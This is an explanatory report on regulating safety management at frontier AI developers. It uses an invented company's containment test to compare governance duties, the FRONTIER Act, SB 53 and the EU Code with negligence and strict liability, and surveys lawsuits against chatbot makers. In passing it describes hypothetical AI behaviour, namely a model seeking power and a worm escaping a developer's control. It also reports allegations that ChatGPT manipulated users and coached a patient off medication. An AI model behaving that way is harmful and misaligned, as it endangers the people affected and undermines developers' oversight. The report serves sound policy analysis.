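# Governance duties or stronger liability: how to regulate safety management inside frontier AI developers

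## What is the choice between governance duties and stronger liability?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before it releases such a model, its staff have to judge whether the model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders see little of this work. Lawmakers who want companies to do it well have two broad options. They can impose governance duties, which are legal requirements on how a company or its managers organise and oversee safety. A company can breach these duties before anyone comes to harm. Lawmakers can instead strengthen liability, making a company more likely to pay for harm it causes, or making it pay more, while letting it decide how to organise itself.

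### What internal safety governance consists of

Internal safety governance means a developer's arrangements for deciding who assesses risk, who checks the assessment, who makes decisions and who can stop work. Staff first assess risk by testing the model for dangerous capabilities, attacking its safeguards and writing up what they find. Somebody else then needs to check the result. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who build it. They have strong reasons to want it finished and may play down a worrying result without noticing.

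In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of audit: audits of the model, of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, protection against theft) and of governance rules, such as who may override a decision to hold back a release. In their comparison, model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they also cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper, and their findings stay current for longer.

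Decision rights determine who may approve or halt a test or a release. Several developers have set these out in safety frameworks, which are written policies on dangerous capabilities, the safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides. Some frameworks commit the company to pause if its safeguards fall short. Because a pause would be extremely expensive, Schuett expects the staff involved to lean towards finding the safeguards adequate.

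The board sets the company's priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its top executives. Its members are called directors. Officers are the senior executives who run the company from day to day, such as the chief executive or the chief risk officer. One person can be both a director and an officer. Directors who hold no executive post work part-time and depend on the officers for information, and the officers may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a team that reports to the board and is independent of the executives. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit advises it on how reliable that account is.

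Staff also need a channel for raising concerns. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power. The research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Without a protected way to bypass the research lead, the board may never learn about the engineer's concerns.

A company can have one of these parts and lack the others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published policies. One framework describes separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in development timelines and product launches. The graders still gave it zero for both audit and oversight because they found no mention of internal audit, external auditors or a board risk committee. The company may have such bodies, since the grades cover only what it has published.

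Some dangers come from the developer's organisation, and no rule about models would cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give three examples: a developer might guard a powerful algorithm badly, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such things. They conclude that regulation should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities.

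### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, wants to find out whether its new model can break into computers. It runs the test on machines that should have no connection to the outside world, and the engineers who set them up are confident that the isolation works. Larkfield's head of security proposes a small independent team to check the isolation before every test, with the power to cancel a test and report directly to the board. The team would cost money, and its checks would delay the test and perhaps the release.

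van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe the sort of accident that the team would be there to prevent. Researchers who are assessing a model prompt it to create a computer worm. The worm gets out through a weakness in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. If this happened at Larkfield, much of the loss would fall on hospitals, shops and households that had never dealt with the company.

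These outsiders have no bargaining power. Weil (2025) observes in *The Case for AI Liability* that customers harmed by an AI system can demand compensation or switch to a competitor. That gives the company some reason to be careful. The owner of an infected machine who has never been a customer can do neither. Larkfield therefore keeps everything it saves by turning the team down but bears only part of the loss if the isolation fails. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality, and it is the basic reason for public intervention here.

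Competition makes matters worse, because a rival may release first and win customers while Larkfield waits for its checks. Every developer might prefer that all of them verify their isolation, yet each might hesitate to be the only one that does. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about contagion, in which one company's carelessness weakens the others' incentives to proceed responsibly. A proposal in Lawfare attributes underinvestment in safety to this race, slow regulation and companies' inability to pay damages beyond their means.

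Larkfield would still have reasons to spend money on safety. An escaped worm could wreck its own systems and reputation, and many of its engineers presumably care about the people outside. But on this argument, it would spend less than if it bore the whole loss. Opponents of tort liability can accept that much, and the disagreement is mostly about how to make developers bear more of the loss. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against using tort suits for this purpose, but holds that any sound regime must make developers bear the harm they impose on others to some meaningful extent.

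### Two questions that sort the instruments

The legal scholar Steven Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified legal methods by when they apply, what sanction they carry and who enforces them. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, divided the timing into three stages. The state can prevent an act, as when it refuses a nuclear plant permission to operate. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for having no sprinklers even if there has been no fire. Or it can wait for harm and make whoever caused it pay. For the choice between governance duties and liability, the distinction that matters most is whether an instrument applies to conduct before harm or only once harm has occurred.

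The other choice is whether liability falls on the company or on a person. A court can punish a company only by taking its money. A person usually has far less money but can go to prison, and Open Casebook gives this as a reason why criminal law can deter individuals more than civil damages do.

Two of the instruments belong to tort law, under which people who suffer harm can sue for compensation. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand, and who must compensate you however sturdy the cage was. Courts reserve strict liability for a few activities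 that remain unusually dangerous even when done carefully, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add new ones.

| Instrument | When it applies | On whom it falls | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required risk committee | Before harm | Company | The committee is missing or does not do its work |
| Fine for breaching a safety framework | Before harm | Company | The company departed from its own written policy |
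| Negligence | After harm | Usually the company | Lack of reasonable care, which caused the loss |
| Strict liability | After harm | Usually the company | The activity caused the loss |
| Penalty on a named manager | Before harm, though often an accident prompts the inquiry | Person | The manager failed to take reasonable steps |

The table leaves out Shavell's question of who enforces each instrument. Tort law relies on victims to sue, whereas public officials normally enforce the other three instruments. That matters for Larkfield because nobody outside the company knows how it isolates its test machines. Until something goes wrong, there is no victim who could sue, and an official will discover the missing check only by inspecting the company or hearing from its staff.

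### Larkfield's decision under each instrument

If the law requires only that Larkfield have a risk committee of directors, Larkfield does not have to fund the isolation team. A director who knows something about security may ask how anyone can be sure the test machines are isolated, hear that the people who built them checked them, and insist on funding the team. A committee that hears only from the head of research may never ask. If a worm then escapes, the regulator will examine whether the committee existed and did its job. Larkfield could pass that examination even if no one had ever verified the isolation, and the hospitals would get no compensation under this rule.

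A fine for breaching the safety framework gives the team firmer support, provided that Larkfield wrote the independent check into its framework. A single unchecked test is then a breach, even if nothing escapes. But a company that drafts its own framework can reduce its exposure by promising less, so the fine's effect depends heavily on whether the law sets minimum contents. If there is an accident, the fine goes to the state, and victims have to seek compensation separately.

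Under negligence, Larkfield's lawyers have to guess what a court would later consider reasonable. Courts treat a departure from industry custom as strong evidence of carelessness, so refusing the team is riskier if other developers already verify isolation independently. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes negligence as a higher bar for claimants while norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging. One scholar in the article nevertheless expects negligence liability to push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

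After an escape, the owners of the damaged machines would sue, and the rejected budget request would be some of their best evidence. They might not need to explain the model's inner workings to prove fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. A court might draw a similar inference if a worm gets out of a supposedly isolated environment, although Larkfield would have a counterargument if the cause was an unknown flaw in widely used software.

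Weil expects the court's inquiry to be narrow. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, a court would ask whether Larkfield followed established containment practice, but probably not whether it should have built a model with such skills at all.

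Strict liability gives Larkfield a reason to consider that larger decision too. The company pays for the damage whether or not it funded the team, so it has to compare the team's cost with the damages the team would probably save it. It might fund the team, find a cheaper precaution that works as well, or abandon the test. No judge has to know which of these is best. Claimants must still trace the harm to Larkfield's model, which may be hard if the worm has passed through many hands. The incentive also weakens once the possible damages exceed what Larkfield owns, because the company has no financial reason to fear damages it cannot pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

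Suppose the law makes Larkfield's head of research answerable by name for safe testing, and a regulator can fine her or bar her from similar posts if she fails to take reasonable steps. She now has something of her own to lose when she weighs the budget request. She may approve the team, but she may also collect signed assurances from the engineers, which protects her without improving the isolation. After an escape, investigators would reconstruct what she knew and what she did about it.

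In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) ask whether such a penalty adds anything when the company is already liable, an old question in the economics of law. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, separate this from the question of how to structure the company's own liability. For Larkfield, the first question is whether the head of research should have anything personal at stake, and the second is what the company should owe and whether its efforts to prevent the accident should reduce that amount.

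### Where the two routes overlap

In practice, the columns of the table overlap. A duty to have a risk committee has little force unless someone can penalise a company that ignores it, so governance duties come with liabilities of their own. A court hearing a negligence claim rules after the harm, but it mostly examines what the company did beforehand. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that developers' duties of care include deliberating adequately about risks before major decisions. This is a rule about internal governance that victims would enforce by suing.

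Breaking a safety statute also has consequences in tort. If the statute aimed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If the law required independent verification and Larkfield skipped it, the company could owe the state a fine and have a much weaker defence against the hospitals. Complying with the statute has a weaker effect, since by default it counts as evidence of reasonable care but does not rule out liability.

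Company and individual liability are also hard to separate. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that English law attributes a crime to a company through a senior manager who acted within the scope of their authority. Prosecutors therefore need a person with a guilty mind to make a case against the company, and there is no such person when an AI system misbehaves on its own.

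Liability can even discourage the arrangements that a governance duty would require. Larkfield's isolation team would write reports, some of which would describe weaknesses, and a claimant's lawyer could later read those out in court. A cautious legal department might prefer that nobody write them. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this danger in negligence law generally and suggest several remedies. A legislature could require companies to investigate and document their risks, or provide that doing so counts in their favour. It could also replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks, so that Larkfield could not reduce its liability by staying ignorant of them.

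## What governance duties do frontier AI developers face, and which are proposed?

As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes states legislating in its absence. American developers are therefore subject mainly to state laws, and to the EU's AI Act if they offer their models in Europe. Several proposals are also before Congress. These laws and proposals differ widely in how much they regulate a company's management. Some only require a developer to describe how it manages safety. Others may also require it to follow that description, create particular posts or committees, or let outsiders judge whether its safety management is good enough.

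### Which companies the rules cover

Most frontier AI laws apply to developers that used more than a set amount of computation to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that no research shows models becoming especially dangerous at that threshold. The number was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

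They also think the measure is getting worse. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which did better with more computing time per question. A far smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers often restart failed training runs from an earlier checkpoint, and they use models to generate training data for other models. A statute has to specify whether that computation counts. The question becomes harder if a developer uses a model above the threshold to find a better design, then uses that design to train a powerful model below the threshold. Two states could answer differently, so the law could cover a model in one state but not in the other.

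Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies whose yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, exceeds some threshold. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. They think regulation should for now mainly help the government and the public learn what the risks are. Dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, before anyone has agreed how to measure them, and a rule that applies to the company would already be in force by then. Spending is also only a proxy, so the rule would not cover a small company that developed a dangerous model cheaply.

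The most detailed federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines the two kinds of test. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with the size of the company. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced it to the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June.

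| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed body |

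The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles one of the ambiguities. But the framework has to cover only models above the computing threshold, so even a very large developer could leave out a model like o1-mini. The official who administers the Act could raise the threshold as technology advances but could not lower it. If dangerous capabilities came to need less computation, Congress would have to amend the Act to lower it.

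### Describing governance and keeping to the description

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern for American law. Its fuller duties apply to developers above the 10²⁶-operation training threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices the company uses to ensure it carries out the rest of the framework, but the company can choose those practices.

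Larkfield, the invented developer, could therefore limit its exposure by promising little. In its framework, it might promise only that the head of research will review all dangerous tests, and leave out the independent team that its head of security wants to check that test machines are isolated. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and materially misleading statements about compliance also count as violations.

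SB 53 is more prescriptive about whistleblowing. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and present the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. This lets a safety evaluator's concerns reach the board even if a research lead is obstructive. However, the protection from retaliation depends on the employee's job, so the engineers who set up Larkfield's test machines might not qualify.

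New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, so it is not yet in effect as of December 2026.

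The FRONTIER Act would extend the approach to the whole country and add minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 lacks. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set these requirements and would have to review them every year. Larkfield could no longer limit its exposure by writing a framework that commits it to little. How much this helps would depend on the regulations, because the bill itself requires only information on how the company implements "internal governance practices".

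It is more specific about some decisions. A large developer would have to set out how it uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use one internally. It would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The developer could still weaken its framework, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change.

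### Prescribed posts and committees

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers a company's internal organisation in more detail. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories commit to define who is responsible for this risk at every level of the company and to give those people adequate resources.

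The Code presumes that the following arrangement is sufficient. A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and may not also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit assures the board that the process is adequate.

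This would change who hears about the isolation team at Larkfield. The head of research would still own the risk, but an executive who isn't responsible for releasing a model would monitor how she handled it, and a board committee would expect to hear from both of them. The Code specifies responsibilities in more detail than veto powers, so the monitoring executive would not necessarily be able to cancel a test.

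Signing the Code is voluntary, and departing from it is not an offence in itself. But the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a provider that does not follow the Code must show another adequate way of complying. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and takes commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount. Its power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

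Schuett argues for internal audit, the last post listed in the Code. He starts from the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. In that model, managers handle the risks of their own work, specialist staff help and challenge them, and internal auditors, the third line, check whether those arrangements work.

Schuett thinks frontier developers need this check because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and a company may be unable to contain the harm once a model is in use. He also sees little sign that developers follow ordinary good practice in risk governance. Auditors could find ineffective risk procedures and receive complaints from staff.

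He concedes that audits slow a company down, that executives may capture auditors meant to be independent of them, and that an audit helps only if the auditor can recognise a bad practice. The last limit seems to me the most serious for AI, where few practices have a long record.

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires an internal audit function. The nearest American counterpart to the Code's list of posts is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because it is voluntary, a signatory would not be fined for failing to set up the committee, though it would face embarrassment.

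### Outside judgment of adequacy

An outside auditor can check whether Larkfield did what its framework promised, but checking whether the promise was good enough is a separate and much harder job. State law has begun to address auditing, with Illinois's SB 315 adding audits to the pattern that California set. California's AB 1405, as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and would let members of the public report misconduct by them. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, presents the June draft as a way to raise leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowing to national standards.

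The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. Every large developer would hire an independent auditor once a year to check whether it had complied with its own framework. Neither could hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report any material departure from the framework and the reasons for it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

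The auditor would also have to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring a responsible executive. The bill doesn't list such a post among the things a framework must cover, but an auditor would probably point out its absence. "Empowerment" could matter more than "designation", because an auditor who took the word seriously would ask whether the executive had ever stopped anything.

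Very large developers would face a second check, by an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

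To apply that standard, an assessor has to estimate how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, then weigh that risk against benefits that may be years away. Two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and a developer that expects large benefits from its model could argue that they justify more risk. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments, which might reduce the disagreement.

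The assessor would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain in writing what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill does not generally require the company to carry out the recommendations, but leaves regulations to define when corrective action is compulsory. If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model.

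Since the company hires its own assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether assessors were independent of the AI industry. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an assessor only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

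If Larkfield's framework did not cover the isolation of test machines, the annual auditor could still find that the company had complied with every line of it, but a licensed assessor could object to the omission. Larkfield would need an assessor only if it had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $5 billion.

### State law and the new Congress

As introduced, the bill would also remove some duties by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, external auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause targets, so the word "new" does not appear to protect existing laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had already warned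 that the June draft could displace these state laws.

General laws that do not single out AI developers would remain in force. The clause's wording might also allow a state law requiring a risk committee on the board, because such a law does not concern disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The same argument would support keeping SB 53's whistleblower protections. Courts would have to decide how far the clause extends, and developers would no doubt argue for a broader reading.

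The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the July bill does not. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls this protection the draft's best-thought-out provision because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign the rights away. The post also points out that the July bill would let any member of the public, including a developer's own staff, report a serious incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but nothing in the bill would stop the developer from firing staff for doing so.

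Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, with a House majority of at least 259 to 173, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill. The revision would make the federal rules a minimum, so more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

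Trahan had not released the full text by late November, and Obernolte had not agreed to these changes at the start of December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors for the existing bill and predicts that divided government will make the timing of any law uncertain. If neither version passes before the current Congress ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

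Industry and privacy groups disagree about the minimum standard that federal law should set. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel that Keith covered that companies need one harmonised standard, and that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. A strong enough federal law could partly meet both demands, but a weak minimum would leave companies with the differing state rules they dislike.

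Meanwhile, the state laws remain. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts to override such laws over the past year, none of which is a statute. States may also add to these laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the panel that he would reintroduce a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

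Other federal proposals regulate a developer's control over its systems more than its management. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require certain companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. If a worm escaped from Larkfield while its researchers were testing an unreleased model, both limits would exclude the accident. Lieu wants the bill passed before January and is drafting another on testing, auditing and disclosure.

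### What the rules demand of named managers

Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act, penalties fall on the developer. The EU Code comes closest to assigning responsibility to particular executives, but if that arrangement failed, the Commission would fine their employer. Larkfield's head of research could lose her job after such a fine, but she would not personally owe the regulator anything.

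The FRONTIER Act contains no separate safety duties for directors or officers, and its ordinary penalty, up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues, falls on the company. A large developer would have to register a contact person to receive inquiries. The lead auditor would have to sign the compliance report, and a senior person at the licensed assessor would have to certify that the assessor's report is accurate and omits nothing material. The bill would not require a comparable statement from any executive of the developer.

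The exception is the emergency order, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making the full finding, but it lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a fresh finding. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, which also applies to anyone who knows of the order and joins the company in breaking it. A person who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

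This would give the head of research a strong reason to obey an order to stop a test, but no personal reason to fund the isolation team beforehand, because refusing the budget request breaches no order. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act has a similar limit. Crowell & Moring, relying on news reports, say it would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. On that description, an engineer could be prosecuted for switching off a safeguard, but a manager who had declined to pay for one would have committed no crime.

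## What liability do developers and their managers face, and how could it be strengthened?

If a worm escapes from one of Larkfield's unchecked tests, the people it harms can sue the company, and shareholders may try to sue the directors. Most AI cases so far concern chatbots and driving software, so lawyers have to reason by analogy about an escaped model.

### Proving a claim against a developer

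*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The claimant has to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more than 50% likely to be true.

Nobody can sue for negligence over a test that injured no one, however reckless it was. Courts readily accept bodily harm and property damage as injuries, but they often dismiss claims for lost profits alone and often reject claims for emotional distress with no physical component. A hospital whose equipment the worm ruined would have a better claim than a shop that lost a week's sales because its supplier's computers were down. Some current suits test the limit on claims for emotional distress. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law and its partners sued OpenAI on behalf of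 Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Their lawyers will presumably present the psychosis as an illness rather than as distress.

A duty of care is usually easy to establish, because courts now recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a child's suicide. The court found that the companies behind a chatbot had created a foreseeable risk by releasing it and therefore owed a duty to take precautions. The parties then settled, so no court ruled on whether the companies had been careless.

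A duty is harder to prove when a third person commits the harm. Choi explains that people normally have no legal duty to stop others from doing wrong unless they have a special relationship with the wrongdoer, such as custody, or have actively increased the danger. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). One widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. If she can prove that, she can argue that OpenAI increased the danger, and the usual rule would help the company less.

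In these suits, OpenAI also contends that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the court agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, the claimants cannot use product liability, which lets people sue over a defective product, and must rely on negligence. The widow also disputes that constitutional protection for free speech covers OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). After the claimants amended their suits, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

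To prove breach, a claimant has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. A developer can be in breach even if it didn't know about a common technique, or if the rest of the industry is just as careless. But a reasonable developer would not have to adopt new research that few people have put into practice. Developers can win on this element, as OpenAI did in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial in a suit over allegedly defamatory statements by ChatGPT. Petrin concludes from such cases that courts will not hold a developer liable merely for releasing a system that it knows can make mistakes. They look at its warnings and at the care it took to reduce errors.

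A developer's own documents can help prove breach. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly designed a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication. In their complaint, her parents cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users are not allowed to override the rulebook's ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice has less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. Their allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not yet answered them in court when the article appeared. The hospitals could use Larkfield's rejected budget request in the same way.

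### Causation when a user or an agent intervenes

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the connection between them was not too remote or unforeseeable. For Larkfield, the first requirement means showing that the independent team would probably have found the weakness, which would be hard if the cause was an unknown flaw in standard software.

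The second part concerns what Larkfield should have foreseen. Choi writes that the exact manner of injury doesn't matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. That helps the hospitals a good deal, because a company that prompts a model to write a worm can foresee that the worm might escape.

Developers have a better argument against liability when a user tricks a model with malicious prompts or a third party retrains it until it behaves quite differently. Choi thinks retraining gives the developer the stronger defence, since courts have sometimes treated hijacking of a system as foreseeable. But a person's involvement does not necessarily clear the company. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a product liability case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company was found partly to blame even though a person was at the wheel.

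Choi is much less persuaded when a developer argues that the model itself was the intervening actor. A company that releases a volatile system without proper controls is likely to remain responsible even if it could not have predicted what the system would do. Petrin likewise finds that courts examine how companies designed, controlled and supervised a system, without asking whether the AI itself did wrong. He expects real gaps in liability to be rare. They could arise when everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, or when an offence requires an intention that no human had.

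Getting evidence may be a more common obstacle. The hospitals would need Larkfield's test logs and internal messages, and experts who could interpret them. Petrin notes that in suits over autonomous vehicles, it has already been difficult to prove what went wrong inside a complex and opaque system.

### Whether the developer can pay

A successful claimant can collect damages only if the defendant has the money to pay them. Anthropic's filing to list its shares on the stock market gives some idea of what a leading developer could pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from it that the company has $131 billion on hand, which would easily cover a $1 billion accident. But the company has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and if a catastrophe destroyed its business, its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever was left.

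Insurance may not fill the gap. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Larkfield is presumably smaller than Anthropic and would run out of money sooner. The hospitals would then not be fully compensated even if they won on every point.

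### Choi's case for judging the builders

Choi wants courts to concentrate on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He thinks engineers can dissociate themselves from the harm their work does to others when the law focuses on the technology, as rules based on computing power do, or on the product, as product liability does. In a negligence suit, a court would instead consider whether the engineers worked carefully enough.

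That would bring internal safety governance before a court. The hospitals' lawyers could ask who approved Larkfield's test, what the engineers knew about the isolation, and why the head of research thought a second check unnecessary. The absence of an isolation team could matter even if no statute required one. Choi thinks courts can hear such claims without new legislation.

The court would still need to know what good practice is. Choi concedes that decades of effort have failed to produce an agreed definition of reasonable software development. He sees some reason to hope for more agreement in AI, because the field is small and commercial developers use similar methods. Early standards are not encouraging, though. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists broad principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measures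 and thresholds to human judgment.

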